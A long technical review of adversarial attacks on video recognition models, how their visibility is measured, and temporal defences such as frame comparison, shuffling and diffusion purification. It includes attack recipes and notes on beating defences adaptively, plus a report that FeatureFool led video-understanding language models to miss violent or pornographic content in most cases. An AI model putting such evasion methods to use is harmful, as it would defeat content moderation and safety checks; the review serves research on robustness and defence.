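The attack runs the generator partly in reverse, which adds some noise to the compressed frames. It then removes the noise in five steps. At each step, it predicts the finished frames, passes them to a video classifier that the attacker owns, and adjusts the compressed frames to raise that classifier's loss. The number of adjustments rises by two each step, from four to twelve, because early steps tend to settle the layout and later ones add detail.

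The attack replaces the pixel limit with two constraints. A structure loss keeps the generator's self-attention maps, which strongly influence the layout, close to those of the clean frames. The attack also finds similar patches in different frames and makes them share values inside the self-attention layers. A shirt that gets a new texture in one frame should then get much the same texture in the next.

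On 400 Kinetics-400 videos, this transfer attack, computed on a Slow network, fooled eight other models 54.6% of the time on average. Its success rate ranged from 25.3% on the transformer Motionformer to 89.5% on a temporal pyramid network. Temporal translation, which limits how much each pixel can change, averaged 41.9%.

Gao and colleagues call the results imperceptible, but some of their measurements are better evidence that the videos look natural. The attacked frames scored higher than the clean ones on all three automatic quality measures that rate a frame without comparing it to the original. The generator may have reduced noise or compression marks in the source videos, which could make a frame more pleasant to look at without making the change invisible. Their attack also ranked first or second among nine unrestricted attacks on every measure of consistency over time, but the other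 eight were image attacks that treat each frame separately. The comparison has no figures for clean video, so it can't show how much flicker the attack added.

Tests on still images give some reason to doubt that large changes look natural to people. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate real pictures and pictures altered by six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. None of the six attacks, four of which Gao and colleagues used for comparison, produced pictures that people rated as equivalent to real ones. The attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist small changes, which forces an attack to make larger ones, but the results still show that using a diffusion model does not guarantee that people will accept the altered pictures as natural.

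### Blending in a feature map

*FeatureFool*, from October 2025, presents an attack that needs neither queries nor optimisation. The attacker takes a second video, which can be chosen at random, and finds the frame with the most motion. Guided backpropagation then traces a pretrained network's response back to that frame's pixels, keeping only positive signals. The result is a map *G* of the details that the network responds to, often resembling outlines. The attack adds this map to every frame of the video *x*:

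$$x'_t=x_t+\alpha G$$

The strength α controls how visible the map is. The attacker selects a frame from a second video, then perturbs the whole of the attacked video. On UCF-101, selecting a random frame instead of the one with the most motion lowered the fooling rate against C3D from 70% to 53%.

Success and distortion rose together. These results are for C3D on Kinetics-400, with the last column calculated from the reported PSNR:

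| Blending strength α | Fooling rate | SSIM | Typical change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.918 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.886 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 0.508 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 0.386 | 72 |

The claim that the attack is barely perceptible applies to its default strength of 0.4. Going from 70% to 88% took a change about four times as large. At that point, its SSIM is similar to StyleFool's. A viewer could take StyleFool's changes for a colour filter, but faint outlines from another video have no such everyday explanation.

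The distortion figures also don't fit the formula. Doubling α at most doubles the change to each pixel, which would lower PSNR by about 6 decibels, but the reported PSNR fell by more than 12 decibels between α = 0.4 and α = 0.8. Something other than the blending strength must have changed, so the exact point where quality drops sharply is uncertain.

The term "zero-query" also needs qualifying, because the 70% result used a map computed on C3D, the same model it attacked. With a map from I3D, the rate fell only to 67%, which makes the attack more credible against an unknown model. In the same paper's tests, floating comments did better than the feature map in three of six model-dataset combinations, but they needed thousands of queries.

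The attack also worked on two language models that answer questions about video. The researchers asked them whether 60 clips contained violence, crime or pornography. After the attack, the models missed the harmful content in 70% to 77.5% of cases, depending on the model and category.

### What counts as success when the change is visible

Fazlija and colleagues set three conditions for still images. Most people must still give the altered picture its original label, the model must give it a different one, and people who see the picture on its own must rate it about as real as pictures from the same source. Applying these conditions to video is not straightforward.

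If an edit changes what the video shows, the model's new answer may not be a mistake. Four short comments leave most of the scene visible, and a video of a cyclist still shows a cyclist after restyling. The correct label is less clear in targeted attacks. When Cao and colleagues raised StyleFool's final perturbation limit from 5% to 20%, the average number of queries for C3D on UCF-101 fell from 65,066 to 6,553, but the target-class video showed through the original. Patches found by evolutionary search similarly display pieces of another video. StyleFool's viewers judged only whether the videos looked natural or real. Asking viewers to name the action would show whether the original label was still obvious.

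Whether an edit looks natural also depends on where the video appears. Floating comments would be normal on some entertainment sites but out of place in security footage. A colour filter could look normal on a social media upload, but a guard would notice if a familiar corridor changed colour. StyleFool's restyling also takes 21 to 28 minutes per video, which suits uploads better than live feeds. A viewing test should therefore tell people where the video is supposed to come from and include ordinary videos from that source for comparison, since a grainy picture is suspicious only if the others are sharp.

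An altered video is easier to spot when the viewer also has the original. StyleFool's viewers had both versions but didn't know which was which. A moderator comparing an upload with a trusted copy would know, and any visible difference would be a warning. Most viewers don't have the original, so testing them with single videos is more realistic.

Some attacks don't need to fool the audience. Someone who uploads a banned video wants people to understand it and may not care that it has obviously been edited. The edit has to look natural only if a human moderator checks what the classifier lets through.

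## Measuring whether people notice

Suppose a 40-frame clip shows a plain grey screen, with every pixel value at 128. An attacker could make every frame one grey level brighter, or make the frames alternately one level brighter and one level darker. The attacker could also leave 39 frames clean and make the remaining one 40 levels brighter. All three perturbations have a MAP of 1:

| Perturbation | MAP | Average change between neighbouring frames | PSNR |
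|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on every frame | 1 | 0 | 48.1 dB |
| +1 and −1 on alternate frames | 1 | 2 | 48.1 dB |
| +40 on one frame | 1 | 2 | 32.1 dB |

The third column treats the clip as a loop, as the flickering attack's roughness measure does.

A viewer would almost certainly miss the steady tint, because nothing flickers and a difference of one grey level is too small to notice without the original alongside. The single bright frame would probably look like a flash, since a typical screen emits about 80% more light at a pixel value of 168 than at 128. It is harder to predict whether a viewer would notice the alternating tint. MAP is the same for all three, the change between frames is the same for the alternating tint and the flash, and PSNR is the same for the two tints.

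Even together, the three numbers can't be used to tell whether people would notice the change. In the bright frame, the attacker could instead raise a random half of the pixels by 40 levels and lower the other half by 40. All three numbers would stay the same, but the flash would become a brief burst of noise with a much smaller change in overall brightness.

### What each measure misses

PSNR comes from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel changes:

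$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Doubling every change lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels. Because PSNR is based on squared changes, one large change counts for more than many small ones, so the bright frame scores 16 decibels worse than the tints. But PSNR doesn't depend on where or when the changes occur, so rearranging the frames of a perturbation can turn a slow fade into a rapid flicker without affecting the score.

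No PSNR value marks the point where changes become visible. *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that existing models of human vision allow distortion that leaves images with an average PSNR of 25 to 35 decibels. These models allow larger changes where people are less likely to see them. The bright frame's PSNR of 32.1 decibels is within that range, but its change is spread evenly over a plain screen, where nothing hides it.

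SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Brightening a whole frame evenly affects only the brightness part of the score, so with the usual constants the frame that jumps from 128 to 168 still scores 0.964. That would pass the 0.95 minimum that Mu and colleagues took from research on still images. SSIM also does not measure the jump between neighbouring frames.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the original and perturbed versions of a frame through a pretrained image network and measures the distance between their features. Its weights are learned from people's judgements of which distorted patches look closest to the original. This makes it better than PSNR at detecting many kinds of visible damage, but it still compares one frame at a time. An adversarial perturbation could also distort the network's features and make the score unreliable.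 *IOI* (2024) describes such an attack on image and video quality measures.

VMAF (video multimethod assessment fusion), developed at Netflix, combines several measures into a score from 0 to 100, using a model fitted to viewers' ratings. It accounts for movement in the original video, but not for flicker that an attack adds. Its other components mainly compare detail, so a video with a uniform tint that changes from frame to frame could still score well. The viewers rated compressed and resized video, which looks different from adversarial noise.

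Warping-based temporal inconsistency does measure changes over time. In the version used by *FeatureFool*, *d*(*a*, *b*) moves frame *b* along the estimated motion to line it up with frame *a*, then averages the absolute pixel differences. It leaves out pixels that are hidden in one of the frames. The index for a clip of *T* frames is

$$\mathrm{TI}=\frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\bigl[d(x_t,x_1)+d(x_t,x_{t-1})\bigr]$$

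On the grey clip, where nothing moves, the steady tint scores 0 and the alternating tint scores 1.51. The single bright frame scores 1.54 in the middle of the clip but 20.5 at the start, because the index compares every later frame with the first one. A sparse attack on the first frame would therefore score about thirteen times higher than the same attack a few frames later. The index also gives no extra weight to the flicker rates that people see best. Errors in the motion estimate raise the score even for a clean video, so an attacked clip needs its clean version as a baseline.

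### How clean frames improve the average

Most papers report one score for the whole clip. *FeatureFool* averages SSIM over the frames and computes PSNR from the error over the whole clip. With one bright altered frame in 40, that frame has an SSIM of 0.964 and a PSNR of 16.1 decibels, but the clip has an SSIM of 0.9991 and a PSNR of 32.1 decibels.

If an attack alters one frame out of *T*, the whole clip's PSNR is 10 log₁₀ *T* decibels higher than the altered frame's, or about 15 decibels higher for a 32-frame clip. Adding unaltered frames would raise the score further without making the altered frame any harder to see. Averaging the PSNR of individual frames is worse, because any unaltered frame has infinite PSNR, which makes the average infinite.

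Reporting the worst frame, as Li, Aich and colleagues did for GEO-TRAP, avoids this problem, but it gives a frame shown for a twenty-fifth of a second the same score as one shown for a minute. Evaluating a sparse attack requires both figures, along with the largest change between neighbouring frames.

### What makes a change visible

People see flicker best at about 10 hertz (cycles a second). Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues (2025), in *elaTCSF*, tested 16 people on a large television whose brightness flickered slightly as its refresh rate changed. In each trial, viewers saw one steady interval and one flickering interval and had to pick the flickering one. Sensitivity peaked at about 8 hertz, and larger flickering areas were easier to see. *How Long Depends on How Fast* puts the most sensitive range at 8 to 15 hertz. *A contrast sensitivity model of the human visual system in modern conditions*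 found that sensitivity changed with flicker rate in much the same way as in older experiments, despite differences in viewing conditions.

Video at 25 or 30 frames a second can carry flicker in this range. An offset that reverses on every frame completes a cycle every two frames, which is 12.5 hertz at 25 frames a second and 15 hertz at 30. Contrast is the size of the brightness swing divided by the average brightness. The smallest visible contrast is about 0.7% at 12.5 hertz and 0.8% at 15 hertz, according to a formula in the current display standard that Cai and colleagues extend. On a typical screen, alternating one grey level either side of mid-grey gives a contrast of about 1.7%. This is about twice the threshold, so someone watching a plain grey screen would probably see the flicker.

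The flickering attack's average offset for a single video was about 2.6 grey levels. If red, green and blue shifted together, this offset would produce a contrast of about 4% at mid-grey, well above the threshold for seeing flicker at any frequency between 2 and 15 hertz. The colour shifts may partly cancel each other's effect on brightness, and real video is rarely plain grey. Even so, "practically unnoticeable" is a surprising description of a change this large across the whole picture.

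The same formula can't predict whether people will see a sparse attack, because it describes repeated flicker over large or smooth areas, while the one-frame attack adds a fine pattern only once. Since that pattern changes each pixel differently, the overall brightness may barely change, and texture in the picture can hide fine noise. The same small change is also easier to see in a dark area than in a bright one.

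*Motion silencing of flicker distortions on naturalistic videos* (Choi, Cormack and Bovik, 2015) reports that motion can hide flicker. In the study, 43 students rated flicker on a moving object in six short videos while an eye tracker checked that they were following the object. The flicker came from switching between high and low compression quality at 3, 5 or 7.5 hertz. It became much less visible when the object moved fast or sped up suddenly, especially where the drop in quality was large. In the video of a tractor turning slowly, movement made very little difference.

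Choi and colleagues varied picture quality, not brightness, so their results may not apply exactly to a flickering tint. But the results do suggest that whether viewers notice a perturbation could depend on which videos are used in the test. Viewers might miss a perturbation in a clip of someone sprinting but notice it in a clip of someone typing.

Scene cuts also hide brief faults. Pastrana-Vidal, Gicquel and colleagues (2004), in *Temporal masking effect on dropped frames at video scene cuts*, cite earlier studies in which people were less sensitive to faults for the first 30 to 100 milliseconds after a cut, or roughly one to three frames. In their own experiment with dropped frames, the effect was stronger just before the cut. An attacker could try to hide an altered frame beside a cut, but I3D and SlowFast are vulnerable mainly at certain positions in the clip, and these may not be near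 a cut.

### The viewing test by Hwang and colleagues

Hwang and colleagues tested their one-frame attack on 15 people, which meets the minimum in an international recommendation for testing television picture quality. They attacked each of four videos at four strengths (2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels) on three models, which gave 48 attacked videos.

Participants watched the original and attacked versions of a video in random order, for three seconds each, with a grey image in between. They then said whether they had noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the original twice, to measure how often people reported a difference when there was none. The researchers repeated the procedure with stills of the altered frames, showing each for two seconds. They also tested videos altered by the flickering attack.

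Participants noticed the one-frame changes in playing videos less often than they reported differences between identical videos. The changes were much easier to spot when the same frames were shown as stills, especially at the higher strengths. Participants easily noticed the flickering attack.

The detection rate was below the false-alarm rate, probably because participants could not see the change and sometimes guessed. The result is more convincing because they knew to look for differences and saw the original within seconds of the attacked version. An unsuspecting viewer without the original would have been less likely to spot the altered frame.

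A viewer can study a printed frame for as long as they like, but in a video the same frame lasts only 33 or 40 milliseconds. A visible difference in print is therefore weak evidence that people would notice the attack in a playing video. This weakens *TenAd*'s case against sparse attacks, which is based on printed frames.

If everyone in the test saw all 48 attacked videos, each attack strength received 180 judgements, but these came from 15 people and only four original scenes. Four scenes are too few to cover dark and bright, still and moving, and plain and textured video. The sample is also too small to rule out that people occasionally notice the change.

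Each altered frame in this test also appeared in isolation, whereas an attack on a live stream would have to repeat the change. The version of the one-frame attack designed for unknown starting points alters four frames in every 32, or roughly four a second. Repeated changes give viewers more chances to notice, and this version's perturbations are also larger.

### Why the flickering researchers disagreed

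The abstract of *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* calls the perturbation "practically unnoticeable by human observers". The evidence for this is the researchers' own judgement and a set of demonstration videos, so the test by Hwang and colleagues is stronger evidence, even though it was small.

The viewing test does not refute the claim for every version of the flickering attack, though. Hwang and colleagues do not say how strong their flicker was, or whether they computed it for each video or used a universal one. Pony and colleagues agree that the universal flicker is visible in their lamp test. Clip length could also matter. The original attack needed more than twice the average offset against R(2+1)D, which takes 16 frames, that it needed against I3D, which takes 90. The models in the viewing test take 32 frames, so the flicker may have been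 stronger than in the original I3D experiments.

Hwang and colleagues expected flicker to be easier to see because people notice changes over time more readily than faults within a picture. But altering one frame also causes changes over time, when the frame appears and when it disappears. Visibility probably depends more on how long a change lasts, whether it repeats and how much of the picture changes together.

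PSNR would not have predicted the result. At the highest strength, the one-frame attack has a clip PSNR of at least 39.1 decibels, because its error is averaged over 32 frames. A flicker with an average offset of 1% has a PSNR of at most 40 decibels. If the flicker in the viewing test was about that strong, the two attacks would have almost the same PSNR, although people easily saw the flicker and did not detect the altered frame. Ranking the attacks by MAP would at least have given the right order, with no more than 0.5 grey levels for the altered frame and about 2.6 for the flicker.

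Viewers can also notice a difference without suspecting an attack. Hwang and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought had caused the difference, so the idea that viewers might blame the lighting remains untested.

### Other tests with viewers

Hwang and colleagues appear to have run the only published viewing test that included both a one-frame attack and a smooth attack on video classifiers. Other studies mostly test whether an obvious change looks natural.

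*LocalStyleFool* (2024) tested how viewers perceived attacks including StyleFool and STDE, the sparse attack that pastes in patches from another video. When comparing pairs of videos, nearly 30% of viewers thought both were real, but viewers found STDE's patches unnatural and suspected tampering. This contradicts the claim that STDE is imperceptible. However, large patches can be conspicuous regardless of how many frames contain them, so the finding doesn't apply to every attack that changes only a few frames.

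*Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) also tested how viewers perceived its logo attack. Viewers rated 15 clean and 15 attacked videos for naturalness without knowing which were which. In a separate test, viewers knew which videos had been attacked and judged whether the logo changed each video's meaning. They said it did in fewer than 20% of the attacked videos from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and in fewer than 30% of those from Kinetics-400.

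Results for still images are another reason to test claims of invisibility. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that researchers often call attacks imperceptible, but visible marks appear when an attack has to work reliably on a robust network. The paper follows this with a study of 35 people. Similarly, a video attack strong enough to succeed on difficult videos may be easier to see than the example printed in a paper.

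### What VCR-Bench measures

Different papers use different videos, models and limits, so Plinskiy and colleagues put 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences into one test system, VCR-Bench (2026). It samples the same frames each time, prepares them for the model, runs the attack and records the new label. It also records running time, memory use and how much the video changed, as measured by PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, VMAF and other metrics.

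The main experiments used 100 videos from Kinetics-400. White-box attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. Iterative white-box attacks ran for 20 steps, and black-box attacks ran for 200. The results below are averages over the attacks. Higher scores are better for PSNR, SSIM and VMAF, and lower scores are better for LPIPS. The results table covers 19 models, and each of the first four below has the worst score in that table on one of these measures, shown in bold.

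| Model | Accuracy on clean videos | Attack success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | **41.9** | 0.917 | 0.090 | 92.5 |
| ILA | 79.6% | 66.2% | 42.5 | **0.912** | 0.084 | 95.4 |
| TANet | 60.6% | 67.0% | 42.7 | 0.921 | **0.100** | 96.2 |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 42.9 | 0.941 | 0.075 | **90.9** |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 43.6 | 0.937 | 0.067 | 94.0 |

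UniFormerV2 was the most accurate model on clean videos, but attacks succeeded least often against TAdaFormer. The ranking of the models by the quality of their attacked videos clearly depends on the measure used. TimeSformer's attacked videos had the worst VMAF score but the best SSIM in this table. Some of the gaps between models are small enough to be chance in a test of 100 videos.

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that successful attacks on TAdaFormer need more visible perturbations. The perturbations could also be more visible because the attacks ran longer, averaging 18.9 steps on TAdaFormer and 11.0 on AMD, which was easier to fool. If an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, videos used against a resistant model go through more steps and may accumulate more distortion, even when the attack fails.

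The benchmark's averaging method also makes the perturbations look smaller. TAdaFormer's average squared error of 15.68 corresponds to a PSNR of 36.2 decibels, but its reported average PSNR is 41.9. Averaging decibels gives more weight to the lightly altered videos, so the heavily altered ones are easy to overlook.

Some of the attacks use a perceptual measure to limit visible damage. One attack has two variants, named after the similar measures LPIPS and DISTS. With no defence, the LPIPS variant succeeded on 93.0% of videos and the DISTS variant on 12.6%. DISTS may be much stricter, or the two limits may have been set at different strengths.

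Judging by the methods that Plinskiy and colleagues cite, none of the 14 attacks in VCR-Bench limits the number of frames it may change. The list includes three versions of the iterative gradient-sign attack, universal perturbations, pixel displacement, StyleFool, BMTC and GEO-TRAP. It leaves out the 2018 l2,1 attack, DeepSAVA, AstFocus and the one-frame attack, as well as the flickering attack. VCR-Bench therefore can't yet compare sparse attacks with smooth ones, although researchers can add new attacks. It can export the attacked videos for inspection, but the published tests did not include human viewers.

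### What a fair comparison would need

The one-frame and flickering attacks differ in two ways. One changes a single frame and the other changes them all, but one also changes each pixel separately while the other tints the whole picture evenly. Hwang and colleagues compared only these two combinations, so their test can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of the pattern within each frame. A better test would include all four:

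| | Even tint | Separate change for each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | A single tinted frame | One-frame attack |
| Every frame | Flickering attack | Ordinary gradient-sign attack |

Every attack should use the same videos and model, at the lowest strength that reaches a chosen fooling rate. The wrong label should also lead by a similar margin across attacks. The flickering attack stops increasing the wrong label's lead once it reaches a small margin, while the one-frame attack runs for a fixed 30 steps and may use a stronger perturbation than it needs. Some combinations might never reach the chosen rate, which would be useful to know. Leaving out videos where an attack fails would make that attack look less visible than it is.

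Viewing conditions need similar care. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) used a room with controlled lighting and mid-grey walls for its 18 participants. An online study reaches more people, but researchers can't control the participants' screens. *IOI* collected 8,220 answers from 685 people online after excluding 200 who failed check questions, and compressed all the videos, including the originals, in the same way. Compression matters for sparse attacks because it can weaken fine noise. It can also carry traces of an altered frame into neighbouring frames, since video formats often build one frame from another.

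Researchers also need to check the viewers. *SMART* (2019), the skeleton attack, tested whether people could see known differences and excluded anyone who scored below 80%. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), a plan for testing altered images, screens participants for colour blindness, which would make a tint harder to see. It also checks that they understand the task, and it calls for at least 600 people per combination of attack and model. A video study might need a different number, but 15 people and four scenes are too few to establish that two attacks are equally hard to see.

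The study should then test separately whether viewers can see a change and whether the altered video looks natural to them. To test visibility, it could show viewers two versions of a video and ask which one is altered, as in the flicker experiment by Cai and colleagues. Because they have to choose every time, viewers who can't see the change would score about 50%, however readily they suspect one. To test naturalness, it should show other viewers single videos without telling them about attacks, then ask them to describe anything odd. Cao and colleagues argue that it could be unfair to use quality measures to compare attacks that limit pixel changes with those that don't. Running both tests would avoid that problem, since people might notice a flicker every time but attribute it to the lighting.

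## Defences that use the time dimension

Some defences compare neighbouring frames and flag the video if they don't match. This can reveal changes that viewers miss, because software can subtract one frame from the next exactly. For example, 15 people failed to notice an altered frame in a playing video, but that frame differs from those before and after it. A steady tint doesn't create this mismatch because it changes every frame in the same way. Other defences reorder, filter or regenerate the frames before classification, or train the classifier to withstand attacks.

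The same defence can provide anything from almost complete protection to none, depending mainly on whether the attacker knows about it. An attacker who does can use an adaptive attack, which computes the perturbation with the defence in place.

### Comparing neighbouring frames

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) checks each frame against a prediction made from an earlier one. The detector estimates the optical flow between the two frames, adds a little random noise to the flow, and moves the earlier frame's pixels along it to produce a "pseudo frame" that should look like the current frame. This process preserves people and objects but usually destroys the fine detail that a perturbation depends on.

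To check a whole clip, the detector replaces every frame with its pseudo frame and runs the classifier again. It then compares the frame-by-frame label probabilities for the original clip, *P*, with those for the pseudo frames, *P̂*:

$$c = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different, so a high value of *c* suggests an attack. For this test, Xiao and colleagues used the 2018 sparse attack by Wei, Zhu and Su against a convolutional network followed by an LSTM.

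Xiao and colleagues report that detection takes about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds and that an adaptive attack barely lowered the detection rate. However, in their published adaptive objective, the attacker alters only the current frame. The pseudo frame takes its pixels from a clean earlier frame, so the attacker can influence it only by distorting the flow estimate. Someone who controls the whole video could perturb both frames and move the pattern along with the scene, so that it also appears in the pseudo frame. CAVALRY-V's perturbations already come close to this, since they follow the motion closely.

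Thakur and Li, in *PAT* (pseudo-adversarial training), avoided estimating motion. They subtract each frame from the average of its two neighbours to get a "transition frame":

$$D_t = \frac{X_{t-1}+X_{t+1}}{2} - X_t$$

A still background cancels out, leaving moving objects and anything that changes abruptly. A small network then learns to tell clean transition frames from ones with added random noise of varying strength, so training requires no real attacks.

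The formula also predicts which perturbations should show up. Each perturbation *E* adds its own trace, (*E*ₜ₋₁ + *E*ₜ₊₁)/2 − *E*ₜ, to the transition frame:

| Perturbation | Trace in the transition frames |
|---|---|
| One altered frame | Full strength in that frame, half strength in each neighbour |
| Steady tint, or a fade at a constant rate | None |
| Tint that reverses on every frame | Twice the size of the tint, in every frame |
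| Unrelated pattern on every frame | About 1.2 times the size of the pattern, in every frame |
| Same pattern on every frame | None |

The trace is exactly half of a quantity that the flickering attack's roughness penalty already keeps small. AdvIT should also miss a steady tint, because moving the pixels leaves the tint unchanged. It is more likely to detect a fixed pattern on a moving scene, because the optical flow moves the pattern to the wrong place.

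This gives some support to the claim in *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* that sparsity helps detectors, although that claim was about detectors that examine single images. The support applies only to slow changes of tint, because the universal flicker changes sharply from frame to frame and should leave a large trace. Neither detector's published tests include a flickering attack.

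Thakur and Li tested PAT on both sparse and dense perturbations. On UCF-101, it detected 92.9% of videos in which the 2018 attack had altered 9 of 40 frames, and 88.3% of those in which the 2019 attack by Li, Neupane and colleagues had altered every frame. PAT's AUC, the probability that it gives a random attacked video a higher score than a random clean one, was 97.6% for the sparse attack, compared with 97% for AdvIT, and 94.1% for the dense attack. Without the subtraction, a detector trained on ordinary frames was right 51% to 52% of the time, little better than guessing.

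A single altered frame could be harder to catch. PAT flags a video only if at least three frames look altered, because lower thresholds flagged too many clean videos. If 5% of clean frames caused false alarms independently, 87% of clean 40-frame clips would have at least one false alarm, but only 32% would have three or more. One altered frame leaves a trace in three transition frames, two of them at half strength, and the detector would have to flag all three. If the attacker alters the first frame, where recurrent networks are often most vulnerable, only two transition frames change, so detection would depend on a false alarm elsewhere in the clip.

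A simpler check labels each frame separately and flags any frame whose label differs from its neighbours'. Thakur and Li attribute this method to *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019), which also uses spatial and temporal denoisers to reduce the perturbation. They report an AUC of 77% for the method on a mixture of sparse and dense attacks, compared with 94.2% for PAT. This check would miss an attack that pushed every frame towards the same wrong label.

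### Shuffling the frames

Hwang and colleagues proposed temporal shuffling as a defence in work first released in 2021. Video classifiers can often label a clip correctly when its frames are out of order, but a perturbation usually relies on each frame being in a particular position. Shuffling the frames should therefore disrupt the attack more than it disrupts classification.

In one test, they attacked every frame of a video and then replaced the whole clip with copies of one attacked frame. I3D labelled only 0.3% of the attacked videos correctly, but 61.1% of these static versions, close to its 69.1% on static versions of clean videos. Each copy still had the perturbation made for that frame's picture, so the attack must have failed mainly because most copies were in the wrong position in the clip.

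One defence splits the clip into short blocks and replaces each one with consecutive frames starting at a random point nearby. With blocks of two frames, positions 1 and 2 might receive frames 4 and 5, while positions 3 and 4 receive frames 5 and 6. Some frames therefore appear twice and others are lost. The classifier labels ten versions made this way, and the defence combines the results.

The table shows accuracy on videos that every network labelled correctly before the attack. The gradient-sign attack could change every frame by up to 4 grey levels, and the one-frame attack could change its frame by up to 8. The adaptive versions average their gradients over many random shuffles, a technique called expectation over transformation.

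| Network | Attack | No defence | Shuffling | Shuffling, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Gradient-sign, every frame | 0.3% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| I3D | Flickering | 29.3% | 82.8% | 59.2% |
| I3D | One frame | 0.4% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| X3D | Gradient-sign, every frame | 1.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |
| X3D | Flickering | 36.7% | 73.3% | 58.5% |
| X3D | One frame | 1.7% | 48.3% | 16.9% |

The defence is nearly useless against an attacker who knows about the shuffling and can alter every frame. It works much better against the one-frame attack, especially on I3D. SlowFast and ir-CSN also kept more than 80% accuracy against the adaptive one-frame attack. X3D did worse, probably because a perturbation computed for one of its frame positions often works at others.

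The I3D result follows almost directly from the settings. The researchers moved each block of four frames by one, two or three positions. I3D's vulnerable positions are four frames apart, so shuffling can never move a perturbed frame from one to another. Frame 31, the most vulnerable, can move only to position 28 or 32, and 56% of shuffles remove it from the clip.

An attacker who understood this could choose a different frame. Frame 30, for example, lands on a vulnerable position (27 or 31) in 44% of shuffles. Hwang and colleagues describe averaging the gradients but not choosing a new frame, so the 96.9% figure may overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

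### What happens under adaptive attack

In 2026, Plinskiy and colleagues tested shuffling and other simple defences on a much wider range of classifiers. The table gives accuracy, combined across models, after the iterative gradient-sign attack (first column) and an attack by Korhonen and colleagues (second column).

| Defence | Gradient-sign | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Shuffling | 5.3% | 24.9% |
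| Temporal median | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 56.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 58.0% |

Shuffling barely changed accuracy under the gradient-sign attack, and the temporal median lowered it slightly. Rotation was the most effective of the six defences against this attack, although it does not use the time dimension. It may help because resampling a rotated picture disturbs fine pixel patterns. Even so, accuracy with rotation was only 14.0%, which is poor protection.

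Plinskiy and colleagues ran adaptive attacks wherever they could compute or approximate gradients through the defence, and they planned to mark the exceptions. Their table has no such marks, so these figures are probably all adaptive. If so, they agree with the original shuffling paper's adaptive results, in which a gradient-sign attack reduced accuracy to 1–6% on its four networks. The figures contrast with that paper's non-adaptive results.

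The benchmark's lack of sparse attacks matters most for the temporal median, a filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value from several neighbouring frames. Suppose a pixel in a still part of the picture has the values 100, 100, 140, 100 and 100 over five frames. A three-frame median restores 100 in every frame, so even an attacker who knows about the filter would have to alter at least two frames close together. Moving parts of the picture give the attacker more room, because the clean values there differ from frame to frame. The 3.8% figure therefore doesn't show how the filter would perform against a one-frame attack.

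### Filters that erase some perturbations

Smoothing over time worked far better in a July 2026 study, *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) added perturbations to videos of a person's face to stop video generators from imitating that person. The roles are reversed here, because someone who wants to copy the face would use a filter to remove the protection.

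The perturbations target the encoder that compresses a video before the generator processes it. The researchers compared ordinary PGD, computed separately for each video, with a universal perturbation designed to be consistent over time. Each frame of the universal perturbation adds a smaller pattern to the average of its earlier frames. The researchers also trained it to keep working after a filter averages neighbouring frames.

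Researchers fine-tuned a generator on the protected videos and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. Lower scores mean better protection, and unprotected videos scored 0.623.

| Filter | PGD for each video | Consistent over time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Five-frame average | 0.463 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian | 0.469 | 0.111 |
| Low-pass | 0.503 | 0.097 |

PGD gave almost perfect protection until a filter removed most of it. The consistent perturbation gave weaker protection at first but survived all three filters. This is partly because averaging by a filter partly cancels unrelated patterns but not similar ones.

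But many dense attacks on classifiers also use unrelated patterns, and a temporal median did nothing to stop those in the 2026 benchmark. The most likely reason is that PGD computed the protective perturbation without accounting for the filters, whereas the benchmark attacks could probably account for the median. Another test by Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. They dropped the consistency design but kept the training step that includes averaging. The score was 0.010 without a filter, and the three filters raised it to between 0.224 and 0.313, well below the 0.463 to 0.503 for PGD. Training with averaging therefore gave some protection against the other filters too.

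The studies also used different filters and targets, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as running the benchmark's attacks without access to the median.

Huang and colleagues did not test deliberately sparse perturbations. Averaging would spread a single-frame perturbation over five frames at a fifth of its strength, so it would probably weaken the attack without removing it. Their results show a practical risk of concentrating a perturbation in a few frames. When the copier used only one frame, the version without the consistency design scored 0.415, compared with 0.275 for the full method. The researchers explain that this version concentrated its effect on a few frames, which the copier might not pick.

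### Regenerating the video

Diffusion-based purification rebuilds a video with a generative model to remove the perturbation. *VideoPure* (2025) applies this to video classifiers. It first uses temporal DDIM inversion, which runs a diffusion model in reverse to turn the video into noise while preserving its clean structure. The model then removes the noise step by step, guided by an optimisation over space and time. The final label is a vote over the classifier's predictions from several steps, which makes it harder for an attacker to optimise against any single step.

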